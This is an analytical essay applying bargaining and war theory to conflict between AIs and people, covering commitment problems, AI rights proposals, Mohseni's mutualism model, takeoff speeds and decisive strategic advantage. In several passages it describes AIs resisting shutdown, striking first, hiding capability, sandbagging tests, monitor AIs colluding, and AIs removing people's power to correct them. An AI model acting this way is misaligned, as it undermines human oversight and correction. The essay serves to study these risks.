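Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war is 0.8 this year and 1 from next year on. People value a given share 0.95 times as much if it comes a year later. If they fight now, and the war takes 0.1 from them every year afterwards, they can expect 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a year, which is worth 0.1/0.05 = 2 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI can offer them at most everything this year, which is worth 1, and if it sets the terms from next year on, it can give them nothing after that. People therefore do better by fighting, even though both sides would prefer a deal that gave people 0.15 a year for ever to a war.

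This example assumes that people would have no bargaining power later. A later war would still leave the AI 0.1 a year worse off, so people who bargained well could keep up to that much. Peace would then be worth as much as 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.9 to them, and they would have no reason to fight.

War can break out even if people could count on the best later terms. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction of the whole prize, so the loser suffers no additional loss. If war destroys a tenth, people expect 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 a year from fighting now. That is worth 3.6, more than the 2.9 they could get from peace.

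Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down if power shifts by more in one period than the two sides save by avoiding war. If both are very patient, this becomes

Δ × (1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth, the AI's chance of winning has to jump by more than about 11 percentage points.

The side in decline wants to fight early. Here that side is people, who might try to shut the AI down while they still can. An AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first or hide how fast it was improving.

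If the AI's power grew slowly instead, people might prefer a small concession each year to a war. So even where the theory predicts peace, people could eventually give up nearly everything they have.

Powell adds that a side may fight because guarding against the other side in peacetime is expensive. If an AI had to spend 0.05 a year for ever on stopping people from switching it off, the total, discounted at 5% a year, would be 0.05/0.05 = 1, as much as everything there is to divide in one year. The AI might prefer to fight once to remove the threat if that cost less. People who had to watch AIs for ever would face a similar choice.

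### Why Goldstein expects bargaining to fail

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AIs with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. He thinks both disagreement about the odds of winning and commitment problems would be more likely between AIs and people than between human opponents.

A general can't tell from test scores how likely an AI is to win a war. There has never been a war between AIs and people, it might be fought mostly over computer networks, and AIs would make decisions much faster than people. Researchers also understand little of how an AI reaches its goals. This uncertainty matters more if the two sides make different guesses, and Goldstein expects AIs and people to analyse evidence differently. He also expects many people to assume that AIs will always be docile, and so see no need to bargain with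 them.

Power could also shift unusually fast. AIs improve as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may come to improve themselves. A dispute over whether an AI should be allowed to improve itself is especially hard to settle, because any concession to the AI makes it stronger in the next round of bargaining. An off-switch creates the reverse problem, because an AI that accepted one would have less power to insist on the rest of the deal.

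Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Enemies often hold back at obvious lines, such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons, because each side expects the other to stop there too. In his example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. AIs may have no civilians or cities that people could spare in return for the AIs sparing human ones, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

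His remedies include better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, and democratic rights for AIs. Some of his ideas work against each other. He suggests giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so both sides would have a border to respect, but he also wants AIs to identify with existing countries so they are less likely to unite against people.

Goldstein excludes AIs dramatically stronger than people from his argument. He compares them to someone stepping on an anthill, who loses almost nothing in the conflict. His argument therefore applies best to the years before any AI is far smarter than people, which is also when people would have the most reason to act.

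### Giving AIs something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that current law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent, the owner will want to switch, and the law allows it. The AI then has a reason to resist. Because the police and the government would back the owner, it also has a reason to disempower them.

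They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as an attack.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. The exact figures don't matter as long as their order stays the same.

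Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, because it already expects its owner to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs might help, but only under some conditions. If people get 5,000 from attacking a peaceful AI, the law could give the AI 1,500 of that. The AI would then prefer obeying to a war, which gives it 1,000. People would still prefer attacking, which gives them 3,500, to leaving the AI alone, which gives them 3,000. But if attacking a peaceful AI brought in only 3,999, no such law could work, because giving the AI more than the 1,000 it gets from war would leave people with less than 3,000. AIs would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a law that cost them money.

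Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Contracts matter because, if neither side of a sale can sue, the buyer gains by taking the goods without paying and the seller gains by taking the money without delivering. In their example, each side gets 1 if there is no sale and 3 if the sale goes through, but a cheat gets 5 and leaves the victim with 0. Each side expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, both get 2 after a breach, so each side does better by honouring the contract.

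A contract could not directly prevent a war, since the loser might not survive to sue. Salib and Goldstein expect many small trades to make peace valuable. Suppose, to continue their example, that trade brings each side another 200 a year for as long as they are at peace. With the same discount factor of 0.95, that trade is worth 200/0.05 = 4,000. Peace is now worth 7,000 to each side, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack. A side that expects an attack should still attack first, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. On these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do so.

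Trade also helps peace survive a shift in power, because a war that ends trade destroys more. If war destroyed 30 per cent of everything instead of 10, the AI's chance of winning would have to jump by about 43 percentage points, instead of 11, to meet Powell's condition.

But this depends on what people have to sell. If trade were worth only 50 a year to the AI, peace would be worth 4,000 to it, and a surprise attack would again be worth more. Salib and Goldstein accept that the most powerful AIs may need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They intend their proposal for AIs of moderate power, though they think that, because of comparative advantage, these could include some AIs far more capable than people.

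### When comparative advantage fails

Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or check 1,000 invoices in an hour, while a person can write 1 program or check 50 invoices. To check 50 invoices, the AI gives up 5 programs, but the person gives up only 1. If the AI gives her 3 programs for checking 50 invoices, it ends up with 2 more programs than if it had checked them itself, and she ends up with 2 more than if she had spent the hour writing her own.

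The AI would pay her at most 5 programs for an hour's work. But suppose the land and energy that support her for an hour could instead run enough hardware to write 10 programs. An AI that could seize the land and energy would gain more by doing so than by hiring her. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people might keep well-paid jobs when AI is better at every task, because the supply of AI will be limited. But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) notes that even Smith allows for an exception, since starving people to make more AI could be profitable if energy can be turned into more computing.

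Because of comparative advantage, both sides can gain from trade if each keeps what it starts with. But the dispute is about whether the stronger side would let the weaker one keep anything, and comparative advantage doesn't settle that. Comparative advantage also matters less if running an AI is cheap. Once anyone can run another copy, the AI no longer has to give up 5 programs to get the invoices checked, so it would pay her very little to check them.

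### What people need and what an AI would give up

Mohseni's model shows how much the AI would have to need people. It divides all resources between the two sides, with people getting a share *x* and the AI getting the rest. People's wellbeing is

1 − e^(−sx)

where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, so their wellbeing was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*, and people can then reach their old level with a share of only x_h = 1/s. If *s* is 20, they need 5 per cent of all resources.

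The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without human help. The cost that people can impose on it if bargaining fails, γ, is also a fraction of its full output. An AI that cares nothing for people would therefore get θ − γ without a deal and 1 − x with one. It prefers the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ + γ, so it will leave people better off than before only if

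x_h < 1 − θ + γ

The table shows some cases where people need 5 per cent. (It assumes that they need less than this to keep working for the AI.)

| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Most the AI would give up | Can people be better off than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 per cent | yes |
| 0.97 | 0 | 3 per cent | no |
| 0.97 | 0.04 | 7 per cent | yes |
| 1 | 0.04 | 4 per cent | no |
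| 1 | 0.1 | 10 per cent | yes |

In the last row, the AI would be better off if people did not exist, and it shares with them only because fighting them would leave it worse off than sharing. Mohseni doesn't count this as mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides.

The AI's capability affects γ, although it does not appear in the condition itself. If people can destroy 100 units of output and the AI can produce 1,000, γ is 0.1. If the AI grows until it can produce 10,000 and people can still destroy only 100, γ falls to 0.01. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will also be more independent, so both parts of people's leverage shrink.

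A "yes" in the table means only that the AI would accept some deal that leaves people better off than before, but a hard bargainer would offer them less. Suppose people need just 1 per cent of resources to keep doing the work the AI depends on, and would have even less if bargaining failed. An AI with all the bargaining power would give them only that 1 per cent. With *s* at 20, their wellbeing would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.18, less than a third of its old level. Even if the AI could produce nothing without them, they would accept because they would have no better option.

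Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters with an uncaring AI. In 62 per cent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but the bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

If AIs competed for human workers, people's share would rise, but only up to 1 − θ, the full value of their help to the AI. Competition between people would lower that share, because if any one of several groups could supply what the AI needs, they would undercut one another until each got only its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal.

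### How much an AI would have to care

If the AI is fully independent and people can't impose any cost on it, they will be better off than before only if it cares about them. Mohseni gives human wellbeing a weight α in the AI's goals, from 0 for an AI that ignores it to 1 for an AI that wants nothing else. Leaving people the share they need costs the AI κ × x_h units of output, where κ is its output from all resources. Whatever the bargaining rule, α must be at least

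κ × x_h / (κ × x_h + 0.63)

The table gives this minimum when people need 5 per cent. It also gives the value that α must exceed if the AI has all the bargaining power.

| AI's capability (κ) | Minimum weight under any bargaining rule | Weight needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

As the AI becomes more capable, the required weight approaches 1. The exact weights mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's wellbeing. Mohseni concludes that trade cannot replace alignment, though it might give people time to achieve it.

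### Stopping before the AI is too strong

The commitment problem arises again while the AI is becoming independent. In another of Mohseni's results, people who have made a deal with an AI can keep the deal in place by halting the AI's development. If they let development continue, they must make a new deal with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the new deal to be worse for them, even when continuing could have benefited both sides. If the AI could commit to later terms, they would never halt in such a case.

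Mohseni worked through an example in which the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100, varying its later independence and bargaining power. When the AI cared nothing for people, people wasted an opportunity of this kind in 65 per cent of cases. When it gave human wellbeing a weight of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the AI already treats people well in the first period and they have more to lose. The figure fell to 43 per cent at a weight of 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Making an AI care somewhat more about people would therefore not necessarily make them more willing to let it continue.

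An AI's promise is binding only if something can hold the AI to it later, when the AI may be able to outwit its enforcers. Mohseni therefore argues that people should set up ways to enforce an AI's promises while they can still halt AI development.

They would also need to know when to halt. Suppose people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such AIs are fairly rare. A capable AI then has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not its goals are harmful, since even an AI that cares about people may want to keep running. If it values running at 10 and testers catch 40 per cent of the AIs that pretend to be less capable, it gains from pretending unless the downsides of doing so exceed 6. All capable AIs might then pretend, and people could not use the tests to tell which ones were dangerous. This makes Goldstein's call for better measurement harder to act on. Mohseni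 suggests that the decision to halt should not depend on capability alone.

### Which AIs would spread

Even if the first AIs cared enough, later ones might not. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Caring AIs leave a share of their resources to people, while selfish ones keep everything. Monitors detect a selfish AI with a certain probability and take away a fraction of what it has. Selfish AIs spread if

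chance of detection × fraction taken < share that caring AIs give up

If caring AIs give up 5 per cent of what they own and monitors catch one selfish AI in ten, the monitors must take at least half of what that AI owns. Taking 40 per cent would cost selfish AIs only 4 per cent on average, less than caring AIs give up, so the selfish AIs would gradually take over.

The danger is greater if the monitors come from the same population, since selfish AIs would not report one another. Suppose that monitors catch 40 per cent of selfish AIs when nearly all AIs are caring, and take half of what each one has. Selfish AIs die out if they make up less than 75 per cent of the population. Above that level, they take over because too few honest monitors are left. If monitors caught only 12 per cent when nearly all AIs were caring, the tipping point would be about 17 per cent.

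This result depends on how AIs spread. At present, they spread when companies choose to copy them and customers choose to use them, not by hoarding resources, so a model that cheated its users might spread more slowly than an honest one. Mohseni treats such choices as penalties, like those the monitors impose. These choices could be much harsher than a fine, because a company can withdraw a model completely, but only if the company notices the problem and would not profit from ignoring it.

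### Would the AI want everything?

The claim that an AI must care almost perfectly about people depends on the assumption that its goals are insatiable. In Mohseni's model, a more capable AI loses more by leaving the same resources to people, so it must give their welfare more weight. If its need for resources did not grow with its capability, the required weight would not grow either. Among the model's cases where the AI was independent, bargained hard and could do people great harm, the median weight needed was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

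The required weight also depends on how little people need. If *s* rises from 20 to 200 while κ rises from 100 to 1,000, the minimum weight stays at 0.89. It could be far lower if people could live as well as before on one part in 200,000 of all resources, which is Yudkowsky's figure for the share of Earth's sunlight that human bodies run on. An AI with a capability of 100 and all the bargaining power would then leave them enough if it gave their wellbeing a weight of just over 0.001. People need much more than enough energy to stay alive, but the example shows how much the conclusion depends on assumptions about technology and about what AIs want.

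But as Yudkowsky argues, an AI with unlimited goals and no concern for people would not leave them even a tiny share of resources once they had no leverage.

### Are there only two sides?

All three models mostly treat people as one party and AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein think this may be realistic for AIs at first, since millions of copies with the same goals could act as one. It is less realistic for people, because a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. A company might therefore start a conflict that humanity as a whole would have avoided.

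People would also have unequal leverage. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls something the AI depends on, such as chips. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI gives no weight to anyone's wellbeing. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI must give their wellbeing a weight of 0.81 even when it is only 50 per cent independent. This is because Mohseni assumes that everyone else bargains less well and would lose more in a conflict, but both assumptions seem reasonable for people who own nothing the AI wants.

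Dividing the AIs could help people more. Mohseni assumes that the harm people can do will shrink relative to what the AI can produce. It might not shrink if some AIs fight on people's side, because their power to do harm would grow along with the other AIs' output. If people and their AI allies could still destroy a tenth of that output, γ would stay at 0.1, and people who needed 5 per cent of resources could still get a good deal from AIs that cared nothing for them. But people would have to trust the AIs defending them, so at least some AIs would still need to be aligned.

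### Would an AI that needs nobody have a reason to do harm?

According to Mohseni, Barnett replies that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If its goals are limited, it can achieve them without taking anything people use. This reply resembles Bales's point about AIs so capable that they would gain nothing from controlling people.

Mohseni accepts that people would then keep what they had. They would end up worse off only if the AI wanted their resources, but it could get those without a war by outbidding people for land and energy, as in the farmland example. Mohseni compares this with the decline of working horses. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them. But horses never owned land or had any say in the law, so their decline shows what can happen to those without leverage, not how people would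 lose theirs.

Even an AI with limited goals might take away people's ability to correct it. Mohseni assumes that people value this ability as well as what they consume, and that no gain in consumption would make up for losing it completely. Suppose they value the two equally and, if they had full control of an AI, would change its goals half the time. If that AI had nearly everything it wanted and all the bargaining power, it would have to give human wellbeing a weight of at least 0.5 before it let them keep that control. The required weight does not grow with the AI's capability, but it rises as people become more likely to correct the AI. So an AI could leave people rich and still disenfranchise them in Bales's sense, because it would lose more by letting them change its goals than by keeping them comfortable.

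## Whether rivals could catch up with a leading AI

People would have more leverage over an AI if other AIs of similar strength took their side. Hanson expects AIs to obey the law largely because they would fear one another. Neither protection would work against a single AI far stronger than all the others, so it matters how large a lead could become and how long it could last.

### What a decisive advantage requires

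Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for the leader to achieve "complete world domination" even if everyone else joins forces against it, whether or not it chooses to do so. Having the best AI is not enough by itself to give the leader this advantage.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning an AI race would let a country dominate the losers completely. They describe the usual reasoning for expecting such dominance, which is that AIs that can do most work would speed up growth and research, and that a country far ahead in both would also be far ahead in weapons.

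Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to gaining a decisive military advantage from AI. The United States might win an all-out war with China, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. Katzke and Futerman (2024) conclude in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give a state a decisive advantage only if that state could disable its enemies' nuclear deterrents. The state's military power would also have to grow extremely fast, or other states could keep up by building their own AIs.

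Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every missile the enemy fires. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. Luisa Rodriguez notes in her summary of a podcast on the subject that an attacker also cannot rehearse a first strike on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an enemy's 300 warheads would leave 15.

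But a company or an AI might gain control of an army without fighting one. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, probably after its own AIs have taken over the company. This would require a lead in persuasion and planning more than in weapons.

### Would the leader pull away suddenly?

Writers on AI use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from little influence on the world to overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Sotala (2016) explains in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that speed matters because, if an AI could outgrow human control very quickly, its makers would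 have to get its values right on the first try.

Christiano defends a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by which he means that he expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times the current rate.

He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would speed up growth almost as much and be almost as useful to an army. The most powerful AI would therefore appear in a world that already had many very powerful ones, and its owner would be only a little ahead.

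Human evolution seems to be a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AIs useful and will probably improve them steadily.

In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky argued that a small improvement in a technology can greatly change its effects. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but was not yet even a slightly weaker source of power. Similarly, he thought an AI that could hide 95 per cent of its activity would wait, while one that could hide all of it might strike. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AIs from transforming the economy, so growth could look normal until an AI strikes.

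Yudkowsky is right that steady technical progress can produce a sudden jump in effects, though his examples do not show that AI will make such a jump. Even if it did, the jump would help the leader only until its rivals made the same one. If a rival's reactor started working an hour after the leader's, the leader would have an hour to use its advantage.

### The arithmetic of a lag

A rival's lag, *L*, is the time it needs to reach the capability the leader has today. If capability doubles every *D* months and the rival follows the same path *L* months behind, the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by a factor of

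2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | One-month lag | Four-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| four months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| two weeks | 4.5 | about 400 | about 67 million |

A four-month lead hardly matters if capability doubles every year, but it could be overwhelming if capability doubles every two weeks, because the leader would then be about 400 times ahead. "Capability" here can be anything that doubles steadily, such as the number of AI researchers a company can run. The leader might have 4 million of them and its rival 10,000. That would not make the leader's army 400 times as strong, since armies also need factories, fuel and time to build weapons.

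In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued against the view that gradual progress would keep rivals close. He started from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, he argued, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best warships of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A lead of 3 years should therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and a lead of about 4 months if it were 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would gain the ability to take over.

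Kokotajlo also guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. This probably overstates what a technological lead can do, because Germany's army needed fuel, parts and foreign trade that the world of 1910 could not have provided.

In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use all the ideas that others publish, plus the ones it keeps secret. A project can therefore lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. If there are 1,000 public ideas, a project with 100 secret ones is ahead of a project with 80, even if it discovered few of the public ones. He expected leading AI companies to "go quiet" at some point, using public research while hiding their own.

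He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project is 100 ideas ahead and its rival finds 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If research speeds up tenfold and the project is still 100 ideas ahead, the lead is only about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas.

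Kokotajlo compares rival AI projects to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with AI projects if they all keep their ideas secret and find them in the same way. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the gap in seconds shrinks greatly, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

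A shrinking lag could cancel the effect of faster progress. Suppose the doubling time falls from a year to two weeks. If a four-month lag shrinks in the same proportion, to just under five days, the leader is still ahead by a factor of only 1.3. If the lag stays at four months, the factor eventually rises to about 400. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether rivals speed up along with the leader or remain months behind.

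Kokotajlo still thinks that one company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agrees that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he is more sceptical that a company could.

### What closes a gap

Copying a discovery is usually easier than making it. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, which OpenAI announced with a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on a question. The announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. A company that sells access to an AI also lets rivals train their own models on its output.

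Ideas also move with people. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology in the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo expects an AI company to keep secrets better than a whole economy, and he doubts that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the United States.

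Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI lead short-lived. Soviet scientists still had to produce nuclear material after they learned how the American bomb worked, whereas someone who stole a trained AI model would need only enough computers to run it. But if the leader's next model was much better, the thief would have to steal that one too to keep up.

Rivals might also pool their research. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than joining a trade embargo, because progress in AI depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. If a coalition succeeded, its members would in effect be a single large project, which might gain a decisive advantage itself.

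Experiments limit how fast the leader can pull away. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models research as a search through ideas, of which a fraction *r* would work. A researcher picks a good idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so the chance of testing an idea that works is

β + (1 − β) × r

If a tenth of the ideas would work, an AI with β = 0.9 has a 91 per cent chance of success per test and a researcher with β = 0.1 has a 19 per cent chance, so the AI makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. The AI's advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or 9 times.

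In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that chose ideas perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish when each test was slow, as in physical experiments, compared with 9.4 when tests were 100 times faster. Requiring authorisation for some steps also reduced the advantage of intelligence, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in a digital setting.

The model leaves out some ways a smarter AI could save time, such as designing a quicker test. But it shows why a lead in software might grow faster than a lead in medicine or weapons. Slow experiments in medicine and weapons lengthen everyone's doubling time, so the same lag gives the leader less of an advantage.

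### What widens a gap

The main reason to expect a lasting lead is that AIs could take over AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of writers who expect the leader's better AIs to speed up its research, which would give it better AIs still. In this view, the gap could only grow, and even a small lead would become impossible to close. One of these writers, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive.

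Suppose an AI's capability takes a year to double at first, but each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. After 15 doublings, in just under five years, it would be doubling about every two weeks. Compared with a rival on the same path but always four months behind, the leader would be 1.3 times as capable at the start and about 27 times as capable at the end. The final ratio would be about 400 if capability had doubled every two weeks throughout the last four months, but it was doubling more slowly for most of that time. If each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the one before, the leader's advantage would shrink instead.

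Which of these happens depends on whether better AIs speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. New ideas may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and AI researchers need computing power for their experiments. Amadori and colleagues note that AIs might ease a shortage of chips by designing better ones and helping to produce them faster. But factories take time to build, which would give rivals a chance to catch up.

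Money could widen the gap too. A company known to be ahead can more easily attract investors and skilled staff. According to Forethought, a company with better algorithms could use computing power more productively than its rivals, and so outbid them for most of the world's supply. It could then lobby for rules that protect its position. Keeping its best AI off the market would make copying harder, but the company would give up sales that could have paid for more computers.

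### How large leads are now

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch also counted 17 changes of lead, with the median lead lasting about seven weeks.

So far, no company has gained a lasting public lead by being first. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later rounds. The frequent changes of lead are evidence against that prediction, but they aren't conclusive because it was about those later rounds. Rendall and colleagues think the use of AI coding agents in AI development may already be an early stage of AIs speeding up their own progress. If that effect is still small, we can learn little from today's leads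 about what would happen once it was large.

Public releases may also understate the gap. Rankings compare the models that outsiders can test, but a company can use a new model in its own research for months before releasing it. For example, if the leader holds its models back for three months and a rival releases its own immediately, a public lag of four months means a real lag of seven. If capability doubles every four months, the leader would then be ahead by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 2. Public releases can also overstate the gap, since a rival may be holding back a better model than the leader's.

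A company that wanted to build a decisive lead would have good reason to hide it. Frequent changes at the top of public rankings would therefore be weak evidence that no company had one, unless outsiders could also inspect the models that companies keep to themselves.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country or company might also become dominant by growing faster than its rivals, without attacking anyone. Forethought considers whether the country that leads in AI could eventually produce nearly all of the world's output.

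If two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. But once AIs and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can spend its output on making more workers, who produce more output. Growth might then speed up as the economy gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* sets how fast growth accelerates. The equation eventually gives infinite output, which no real economy could reach, but it shows how a modest lead could become overwhelming. If one economy starts with 60 per cent of total output and the other with 40, the larger one has about 67 per cent halfway to that point. By nine-tenths of the way it has 86 per cent, and by 99 hundredths, 98 per cent.

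Trade makes this harder. Countries that trade freely grow as one large economy, so if the United States had 25 per cent of world output and cut itself off, the other 75 per cent could outgrow it. To pull ahead this way, a country or group of allies would need to start with more than half. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent, which is roughly what would happen if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

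Cutting itself off from trade would also hurt the leader. For example, no country can make advanced chips alone without a large temporary loss of output. But if the leader's economy doubled every year or faster, it could soon make up the loss. It could also use the threat of ending trade to negotiate terms that let it keep growing faster than its partners.

Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and their AIs might show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Those robots would then build more robots there. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks such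 an effort would be most likely if democracies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized control of the leading country.

Members of a winning coalition might also fear being cut off next. If 51 of 100 equally rich people cut off the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, they might prefer that nobody be cut off. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could overcome this fear, and a single country's government could prevent its own economy from splitting.

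Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. An economy that was ahead only because of its technology would eventually run out of things to invent, and others would catch up. But if it claimed most of the Sun's energy first, its rivals could have the same technology and still be poorer.

Forethought thinks a single company could also outgrow the world, though it considers this unlikely. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and would have to use it to build factories, robots and other physical capital before another company caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital. To exceed that in nine months, a company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AIs can do all human work, it would need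 almost nine years. Forethought has since become less sceptical, because a burst of progress in software might come first and give the company AIs that could build much faster.

Such growth could be legal, at least until the company became strong enough to ignore the law. The company could grow the same way if AIs with their own goals were running it. They would not need to seize anything as long as they stayed ahead by building faster than their rivals could copy them.

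## How a leading AI is constrained with rivals and without them

An AI may have reasons to hold back, however large its lead. A government might be able to punish it, people might be able to move to a rival, or the AI might gain by leaving people enough to go on producing. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) removes these restraints one at a time and works out what the AI would do. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it.

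### From punishment to a single chance

Thompson begins with a government that can still punish theft. If the AI steals the zinc, people choose whether to take it back and punish the AI, for example with a fine or a cap on its electricity. The AI gains most from an unpunished theft and least from a punished one, so its choice depends on what it expects people to do. If people would lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish it, so the AI will buy the zinc instead. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, they will put up with the theft, so the AI will steal.

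An AI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If people lose 4 each time they punish the AI, a theft of 3 is never worth punishing, however many such thefts there are. A government could punish early thefts at a loss to discourage later ones, but this model leaves that out because the AI and the people interact only once.

Now suppose the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but equally strong AIs control other territories. If the local AI takes everything, people can move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The local AI can prevent this by skimming, or taking little enough that people stay.

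Let S be what the AI gets in a year when it steals everything, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it gets each year once people have left. Its yearly discount factor is δ. Skimming for ever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

Stealing brings in S this year but only s in every later year, which is worth

S + δs / (1 − δ)

The AI skims if skimming is worth at least as much as stealing. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, or

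δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI gets 4 more this year by stealing than by skimming, and 4 less in every later year. The condition becomes 8δ ≥ 4, so the AI skims if δ is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing 28. With δ at 0.3, skimming is worth about 8.6 and stealing about 10.9.

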